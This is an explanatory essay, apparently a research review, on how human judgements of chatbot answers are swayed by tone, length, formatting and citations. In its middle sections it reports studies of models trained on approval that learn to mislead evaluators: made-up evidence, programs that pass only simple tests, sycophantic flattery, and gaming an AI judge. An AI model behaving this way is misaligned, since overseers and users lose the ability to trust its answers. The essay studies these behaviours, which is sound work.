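Most of the five frequent users would probably guess that a model wrote the first sentence and a person wrote the second, and they would probably be right. But the date in the first sentence is correct and the date in the second is wrong. Readers can use words like "testament" to guess who wrote a sentence, but such words indicate almost nothing about whether it is true. Russell and colleagues did not check the articles for accuracy, and noted that accuracy did not seem to be an important cue for their readers. Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers should move away from asking whether text seems human and find out whether it is useful.

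Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested both skills in the same people. They took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers and other sources. They found errors in 52% of the answers and redundant or irrelevant material in 77%. The error rate is for a 2023 model, but their later experiment on readers is still informative.

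Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, had 20 minutes to compare human and ChatGPT answers to up to eight Stack Overflow questions. Both answers had the same fonts and code formatting. The programmers could run code and search the web, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They identified the ChatGPT answer 80.75% of the time, but when an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39.34% of the time.

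Kabir and colleagues asked 12 participants how they had recognised ChatGPT's answers. The participants mentioned good grammar, formal language, length and a neat division into a heading, body and summary. When asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned the logical explanations and the thorough, easy-to-read solutions. The polish that helped participants recognise ChatGPT therefore also helped to make its wrong answers convincing. Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. The study found no significant relation between knowing a topic and catching the errors, though with 12 people it could easily have missed one.

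These readers showed some resistance to polished answers. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and rated it more correct on average, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. That is only somewhat more than the 63% or so expected from choosing among its answers at random, since ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly.

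Readers may judge a text less well when they know where it came from. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) examines how people judge comments that contain fallacies, such as an appeal to what the majority thinks. It reports that labels attributing a comment to a person, an AI or both bias people's judgements of its reasoning. Readers were less confident when an unlabelled comment contained a fallacy, but this difference was not significant when comments were labelled.

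### Which errors lower a rating

A researcher who wants to know what an overall rating measures can compare it with a list of the text's faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did this for 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models had written most of them, and the rest were the human-written references. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall rating from 1 to 5. A different group marked whether it contained each of ten types of error:

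- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow formatting or length instructions
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of information in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

They then used a method called Lasso regression to predict the overall score from the errors:

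predicted score = *b* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*e*₁₀

Here *b* is the predicted score of a text without errors, each *e* is 1 if the workers marked that type of error and 0 if they didn't, and each *w* is the number of points that error takes off. Lasso fits the weights to the scores but adds a penalty for every weight that isn't zero, so an error type that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero.

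Six of the ten types of problem kept a weight. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them far less. The other four types, which include harmful and ungrammatical text, each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so we can't conclude that readers don't mind them.

We can't tell from the regression whether readers forgave factual errors or missed them, because crowd workers also marked the errors. If they missed many factual errors and wrongly marked some true statements, their marks would be a poor guide to where the errors were, and the regression would give factual errors a low weight even if readers severely penalized every one they noticed. The workers agreed least about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64. The AC1 for refusals was 0.94, but refusals were rare, which tends to raise AC1.

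As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an output that the same model had written for a different request, such as a summary of the wrong article. Workers rated these outputs below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked them as irrelevant more often, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. A summary of the wrong article can be entirely true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people first form an impression of the whole text and then find errors that fit it. If so, asking people to rate accuracy and relevance separately will not always produce independent judgements.

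### A confident tone

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions. Some instructions were to write like an authority or like someone cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Others were to use technical language, or simple words as if writing to a child. One group of workers rated the quality of the resulting 1,500 texts, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

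Tone might also change how many errors a text really contains. To better estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked 300 texts themselves for each type of error and called the results "expert" annotations. They knew what the experiment was meant to test, and they acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased.

Crowd workers missed factual errors and inconsistencies that the authors caught, and they missed more when the text was assertive. A cautious tone made workers think a text contained more factual errors than one written without any special instruction. The authors, however, found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complexity had little effect on how many factual errors workers thought there were, although the authors found fewer in the more complex texts.

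Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68 and with ratings of complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This doesn't show that a confident tone raised the quality ratings, because good answers may also seem more assertive. The hidden instructions provide somewhat better evidence, since raters gave slightly higher quality ratings to texts written to sound authoritative than to ordinary ones, and gave the lowest to cautious texts.

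Some cautious texts deserved their low ratings. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious said it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison, but the other answers could still be unhelpful. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that tone affects how many errors readers notice than that it unfairly affects overall ratings.

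*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that a model's statements about its own certainty have a similar effect. Readers were less confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure" than "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model expressed high confidence. Relying on these statements makes sense only if the model is right more often when it sounds sure. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT often used phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", and it warned about risks less than the human programmers did.

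### Length

Longer explanations also made readers more confident in right and wrong answers alike. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measures how well readers' confidence distinguished the two, using a statistic called AUC. This is the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no guide to correctness. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for short ones that expressed only how sure the model was.

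Spending longer on a judgement may not help much. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports experiments in which people judged factual claims, sometimes with retrieved passages or a model's explanation to help. The correlation between the time they took and their accuracy was only 0.099. People who had such help were still fairly confident when wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

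A more recent experiment suggests that longer answers are not always more convincing. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test. Each answer was between 42 and 150 words long and contained an argument and a conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the argument intact. Participants could catch this without outside knowledge by checking the conclusion against the argument.

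Participants rejected an estimated 25% of GPT-5's wrong answers when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. Guessing would have led them to reject half, so they clearly tended to go along with GPT-5. The effect of length is much less certain. The seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, so each figure comes from only two or three questions, and the medium ones may just have been easier. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

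Evaluators can respond to length even when their instructions ask about something else. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), three academics evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the first two of three rounds, they scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, relevance and depth, and in the third they reported errors. Two analysts evaluated the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments.

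The evaluators often rewarded length and formal structure. One complained that a response was too brief to justify its data, although the analysts thought the response was clear and complete. The evaluators seldom objected to irrelevant material. When a user planning a trip to Japan in mid-May asked about cherry blossom, Le Chat recommended three festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would probably have finished flowering. The evaluators also confused the criteria, for example treating a lack of depth as a lack of correctness, so their separate scores reflected a few general impressions. Hosking and colleagues found something similar with the summary of the wrong article.

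All six people who ran the study, evaluated the answers or analysed the results belonged to the research team. The study had three evaluators and did not control the length of the answers, so we can't tell how much of the evaluators' approval was due to length. It does show in detail how people who know they are looking for a chatbot's errors can still miss them. In the last round, one question was about what had changed in a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the error.

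### Formatting and vocabulary

Much larger samples come from arenas, websites where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated how much each feature of an answer raised its odds of winning, after controlling for the model that wrote it and the other features they measured.

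The table gives their estimates for an answer with one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column converts each estimate into the share of votes that answer would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
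| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

None of these features would decide many votes alone, but they often occur together. When two models are close in quality, a difference of a few percentage points in the vote can change which one ranks higher. Adjusting for style afterward can move models up or down the ranking, but it can't show whether the original or the adjusted ranking is right.

Bold text made much less difference in longer conversations. It raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people who have talked to a model for longer have more to judge it by. But they also chose to continue, so they may have been more careful or had different needs from the start. Bold text had no clear benefit in translations, where it usually serves no purpose.

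The main difficulty with such data is that good formatting can be part of a good answer. Headings help people find what they need, and a longer answer may be more complete. Models that used more bold text, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but those ratings come from the same votes, so they can't show whether voters preferred the formatting itself or the better answers that came with it. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed can separate the two explanations.

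### Citations

Votes for answers with citations raise the same problem. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, reports that users preferred answers with more citations, though answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Many citations may reflect thorough research or only give the appearance of it. When Oliveira and colleagues asked Gemini about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, it described the summit's outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics, none of which mentioned the event.

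In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied the citations independently of the answer. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were relevant web pages that a search engine found after ChatGPT wrote the answer. Others saw pages found for someone else's question.

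People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. One citation raised trust as much as five, which suggests that having a source mattered more than how many there were.

The citations appeared as numbers, and participants could see a cited page's address by moving the mouse over its number. When they did this with random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. They may have seen that the sources were irrelevant, or they may have looked because they already doubted the answer. Participants looked at the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them.

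## Does training on human approval make wrong answers harder to catch?

A confident tone, bold headings and a few citations can help an answer win approval even when it is wrong. Training a model to win approval may therefore teach it to hide its mistakes better as well as to make fewer of them. In 2024, researchers tested this with human evaluators and found that training made wrong answers much more convincing. Another group later reviewed the code and found problems that change what we can conclude from the experiment.

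### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a model that can already write answers. People make pairwise comparisons of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, describes the usual way of linking scores to choices, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

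P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, while an answer that leads by 2 points should win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike anything people judged.

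Developers use a reward model to score answers because people can't rate them fast or cheaply enough. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this score is only an estimate of human preference from a limited set of comparisons, but developers use it as the training goal.

RLHF is very effective at producing answers that people approve of. In 2022, researchers reported that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. This comparison measures approval, so it doesn't show how closely approval matches correctness.

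### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Suppose a model could write 100 different answers to a hard question. Ten are right and look right, 20 are wrong but look right, and 70 are wrong and look wrong. Readers approve whatever looks right. Training on their approval removes the answers that look wrong and leaves the others in the same proportions, with two wrong answers for every right one.

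| Per 100 drafts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 33 |
| Wrong, but looks right | 20 | 67 |
| Wrong, and looks wrong | 70 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 100% |

The model is now right a third of the time, up from a tenth. But approval has risen much more than correctness, and readers who used to catch 70 of 90 wrong drafts now catch none. An approved draft is no more likely to be right than before. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

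The same training would produce mostly right answers on an easier question, where few wrong drafts look right. The outcome could also be worse than in the table if the model learned new ways to make wrong answers look right.

### Three kinds of reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in an experiment. They distinguish three rewards:

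- True correctness (*R*\*) is what the developer wants. Establishing it may take experts with no time limit.
- The human verdict (*R*^human) is what an individual evaluator decides, usually in limited time.
- The trained proxy (*R*^train) is the automatic score used in training, which imitates the human verdict.

RLHF directly raises only the score on a proxy for human approval. If the proxy has picked up people's weaknesses, such as a liking for rhetoric, a model that exploits them may also win more approval from people without being right more often. That doesn't always happen, because a proxy can have faults that people don't share. In 2017, for example, researchers trained a summarising model to score well on ROUGE, and it wrote barely readable summaries that any reader could see were bad.

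### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could establish whether an answer was correct. The first used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, designed so that skimming would often fail. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, and the question writers had read them in full. Other annotators then answered without a time limit, and their majority vote determined the correct answer. A separate group had only 45 seconds per question, and most of that group answered wrongly on half of the questions. New readers with no time limit got 93.5% right by majority vote.

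For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. They trained one version of the model with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model that had learned from users' votes in Chatbot Arena.

The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed them all. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation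 between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about the passages. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

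| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions.

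Such an increase can make approved answers less reliable. Suppose that half of all outputs are wrong and that evaluators approve every correct one. With a false positive rate of 41.0%, they approve 50 correct answers and 20.5 wrong ones out of every 100 outputs, so 29% of the approved answers are wrong. At 65.1%, they approve 32.6 wrong ones, and the share rises to 39%.

The real evaluators did worse than that, because they also rejected many correct answers. If half the outputs were wrong, then based on the error rates in the first row, they rejected about 45% of the correct ones before training and 52% after it. The share of approved answers that were wrong would then rise from about 43% to 58%. This is a rough estimate, since the false positive rates come from only some of the questions. The evaluators had two options to choose from, so an error rate of 42.9% was already close to the 50%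 expected from guessing. Three minutes is not enough to read several thousand words, so these evaluators were near the limit of what they could check even before RLHF.

In each setting, at least 71% of the evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. The evaluators had not stopped trying either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the QuALITY model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

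As a check, the researchers also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

The QuALITY model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed. After training, it looked better. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with statistics, and the evaluator took them as confirmation. The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which an attentive reader can catch. The trained model contradicted itself less. Training therefore removed some of the mistakes that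 people can find by comparing sentences in the output, but left those they could find only by checking the passage.

The incorrect programs also became harder for evaluators to follow after training, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead. But the model had learned to pass simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

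The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the code revealed

The result was important because Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models by asking for deception or by designing rewards that encouraged it, but in this study the deception seemed to arise on its own.

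Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment and first ran its code for QuALITY with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original experiment, the proxy rose during training and correctness fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, it had answered B in 88.5% of cases.

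Chandna and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could judge whether the argument sounded good but not whether it was true. Second, the code cut the model's input to 482 tokens, while the passages averaged over 5,000. The researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. Since the model usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, training could only teach the model to argue well for a guess.

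They then gave both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can take much longer inputs. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, so the starting point is unclear, but the gain is large either way. The proxy and true correctness now rose together.

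The researchers had made several changes at once, so they ran another test with the new model and new instructions but with the story missing again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the proxy no longer rose while correctness fell. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern, since the new model or the new instructions were enough to remove it. The new instructions also describe a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which would make invented quotations less useful.

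The re-examination has two larger limits. It corrected only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. It also included no new human study, so nobody measured whether people could catch the corrected model's remaining errors.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate poor supervision, since people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They added that common training software also shortens inputs, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so, and they stood by their conclusion, though they accepted that "unintended" is a matter of degree.

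The reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment but a weaker defence of the paper, which calls the set-up standard and doesn't discuss the text missing from the reward model's input. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it lists the answering model's inputs the same way, and that model did see the beginning of the story. A reader therefore couldn't have known that the reward model saw none of it. The evaluators had access to the whole passage for only three minutes, but the reward model had no access at all.

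### What survives

The measurements of people are still valid. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training. But these results can't support a claim about ordinary RLHF, or an estimate of how much it affects commercial models. The experiment shows only that a model that mostly could not find the right answer, trained against a judge that could not check its answers, became better at convincing people who could check only a little.

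Such conditions occur outside the laboratory. An evaluator who compares two summaries of a clinic's records without seeing the records is in the same position as that reward model. The two groups of researchers disagree about how common these conditions are in training, and neither has data on that. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that we can learn much from the experiment about how often models act on it.

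Their own result shows that the same kind of training can make a model much more accurate when both it and the reward model have the evidence. It doesn't show that the remaining errors are easy to catch. A more accurate model can still have a higher false positive rate, as in the example of the 100 drafts.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the experiment had only ten evaluators, and the increase in their errors was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The reward was also the researchers' own stand-in for human approval. The result is good evidence that a model trained to pass a few simple tests can fool people who check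 programs in the same way.

A more recent study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), trained small models on arithmetic problems and used an AI judge instead of people. Rewarding one of the models for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, but rewarding it for answers that the judge accepted left its accuracy flat. In one fluent solution that the judge accepted, the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A person would probably catch that mistake, so the example shows a weakness in the judge rather than in human readers.

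### The GPT-4o update

A related problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

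OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

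Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions outweighed the positive test results. It released the update, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. It has since called the release the wrong decision.

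The user trial was a poor way to check for this fault. If thumbs-up ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, that flattery would tend to raise its score in a trial that measured whether users liked it. The experts' impressions were more useful, although they too came from people using the model and judging what it wrote. OpenAI has since said it will give this kind of hands-on testing more weight.

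The episode is weaker evidence about cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The fault also differed from the one in the QuALITY experiment in that people soon noticed it. Chandna and colleagues also separate the two cases. They think training on users' feedback has clearly produced misleading behaviour in real products, but that paid annotators' feedback is importantly different.

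### Agreement as a way to win approval

Sycophancy can still make particular errors hard to catch. If a user believes something false and the model agrees, that user is the person least likely to object. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this narrower sense of sycophancy, defining it as the average rate at which a model agrees with false beliefs expressed in requests.

The paper also considers how strongly the training favours high scores. A simple way to favour them more strongly is to have the reward model pick the best of *N* drafts. Suppose that 30% of a model's drafts agree with the user's false belief, and that the reward model always scores those higher. The chance that the chosen draft agrees is then 1 − 0.7^*N*, which is 30% for one draft, 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen. If the reward model favoured agreement less strongly, the chance would rise less, but it would still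 rise with the number of drafts.

People seem to reward agreement. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which 2,405 participants preferred and trusted assistants that validated them. The validation also changed how participants judged responsibility and whether they intended to repair the situation. In another study in the review, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer, and the models made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs. That training aimed at warmth rather than approval, but training on approval may have similar effects if it also makes models warmer.

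*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark about shopping advice, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. The comparison doesn't measure how many of these a careful reader would have caught.

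### Can readers adapt?

Readers might become more sceptical if models become more persuasive. Two experiments from 2026 tested parts of this idea, but neither compared a model before and after RLHF.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Those who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 75% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones. People who saw the arguments therefore caught fewer errors, but their acceptance of right answers rose more, so the wrong share of accepted answers fell from 47% to 44%. With 25 people in each group,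 differences this small could be due to chance.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn from experience. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

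An evaluator who reads hundreds of outputs might learn more than someone could from five conversations. But evaluators who choose between answers to train a reward model often aren't told which answers are correct. If developers had the correct answers, they could reward the model for giving them and would have less need to ask which answers people prefer.

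## Do experts who mark each error reach different verdicts?

Evaluators who never learn the right answers might still judge well if they already know the subject and have to mark each error they find. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on machine translation. Every translation has a source text, so an evaluator who reads both languages can check one against the other. Researchers can also hire professional translators, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition that produces thousands of translations to judge.

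### The 2018 claim of human parity

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They meant that the scores for its translations did not differ significantly from those for human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, in random order.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) retested the claim with Microsoft's own data. They noticed that half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text. Two professional translators and three language researchers without translation qualifications ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence, which they saw with the sentences before and after it.

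On text originally written in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation first. The professionals saw a clear difference, with scores of 2.25 for the human translation and 1.20 for Microsoft's. The researchers' scores, 1.32 and 0.94, did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On text originally written in English, the evaluators as a whole found no significant difference between the two translations.

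Five evaluators is a very small sample, but both groups did the same task, so the difference between their results is probably due to expertise. Neither group had to say what was wrong with a translation.

### How MQM works

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks for a list of faults instead of a verdict. It came out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for comparing translation systems. In their version, a professional translator sees the source and the translation of a whole document, divided into segments of one or more sentences, and does the following for each segment:

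1. Read it in context. Wording that looks odd alone but suits the document is not an error, and wording that would be fine elsewhere but not in this document is.
2. Highlight each error, up to a maximum of five. If there are more, mark the five worst.
3. Give each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style.
4. Give it a severity. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does not change the meaning.

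A formula computes each segment's score from the errors the annotator marks. It adds 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, except minor punctuation errors, which add only 0.1. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, the annotator marks all of it as a "non-translation", which counts 25. Scores therefore run from 0, which is perfect, to 25.

Here is an invented German sentence with a faulty translation.

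> Nach dreijähriger Sanierung wurde die Brücke im Mai wieder für den Verkehr freigegeben.
>
> After a three years renovation, the bridge was closed to traffic again, in May.

The German says that the bridge reopened. An annotator might mark these errors:

| Highlighted text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed to traffic again" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "three years renovation" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
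| Comma before "in May" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

Someone who doesn't know German would probably notice only the last two. Correcting them would make the sentence read perfectly well, but its score would improve only from 6.1 to 5. The same corrections might raise an overall rating from 3 out of 5 to 5.

Freitag and colleagues averaged the scores of three annotators. If two of them marked all three errors here and one missed the mistranslation, the segment would score (6.1 + 6.1 + 1.1) / 3, or about 4.4. The average doesn't show that one professional missed the only serious error, but the highlighted text does, so anyone who reads German can check who was right.

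The error weights are partly a matter of convenience. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. Nobody had measured whether a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

### Separating expertise from method

Experts who mark errors differ from crowd workers who give ratings in both expertise and method, so comparing the two groups can't show which difference matters. Freitag and colleagues separated these differences by collecting three new sets of judgements on translations from the 2020 WMT competition. Crowd workers rated each segment from 0 to 6, six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and six other professionals marked errors with MQM. For each language pair they judged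 ten translations, two or three of them by people.

The table shows where the human translations ranked among the ten. The official Chinese–English evaluation had only nine, because one of the human translations received no score.

| Human translation | Official evaluation | Crowd ratings | Professional ratings | Professional error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
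| Chinese–English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Human translation B from Chinese came last in the official evaluation and second under MQM. Most of that change came when professionals replaced crowd workers on the same simple scale. Adding error marking did not change the rank of any human translation.

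The crowd workers' average ratings were also closer together than the professionals'. For English–German, the crowd workers' averages for the best and worst translations were 5.31 and 4.85, a difference of 0.46 points. The professionals' averages were 5.16 and 3.32, a difference of 1.84 points. The crowd workers rated the weakest machine translation almost as highly as the professionals rated the second-best human one.

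The comparison isn't perfect. Each segment received three professional ratings but only one from the crowd, so the crowd's averages were noisier. In the official Chinese–English evaluation, crowd workers also compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source, so they could not tell whether an unexpected phrase was a mistake or another good way to translate the original.

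That may help explain the rankings of the paraphrased German translation, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. It ranked last in the official evaluation, which used a mix of researchers and translators as raters, and fifth with the crowd, but both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports the same tendency among crowd workers who compared translations with a reference.

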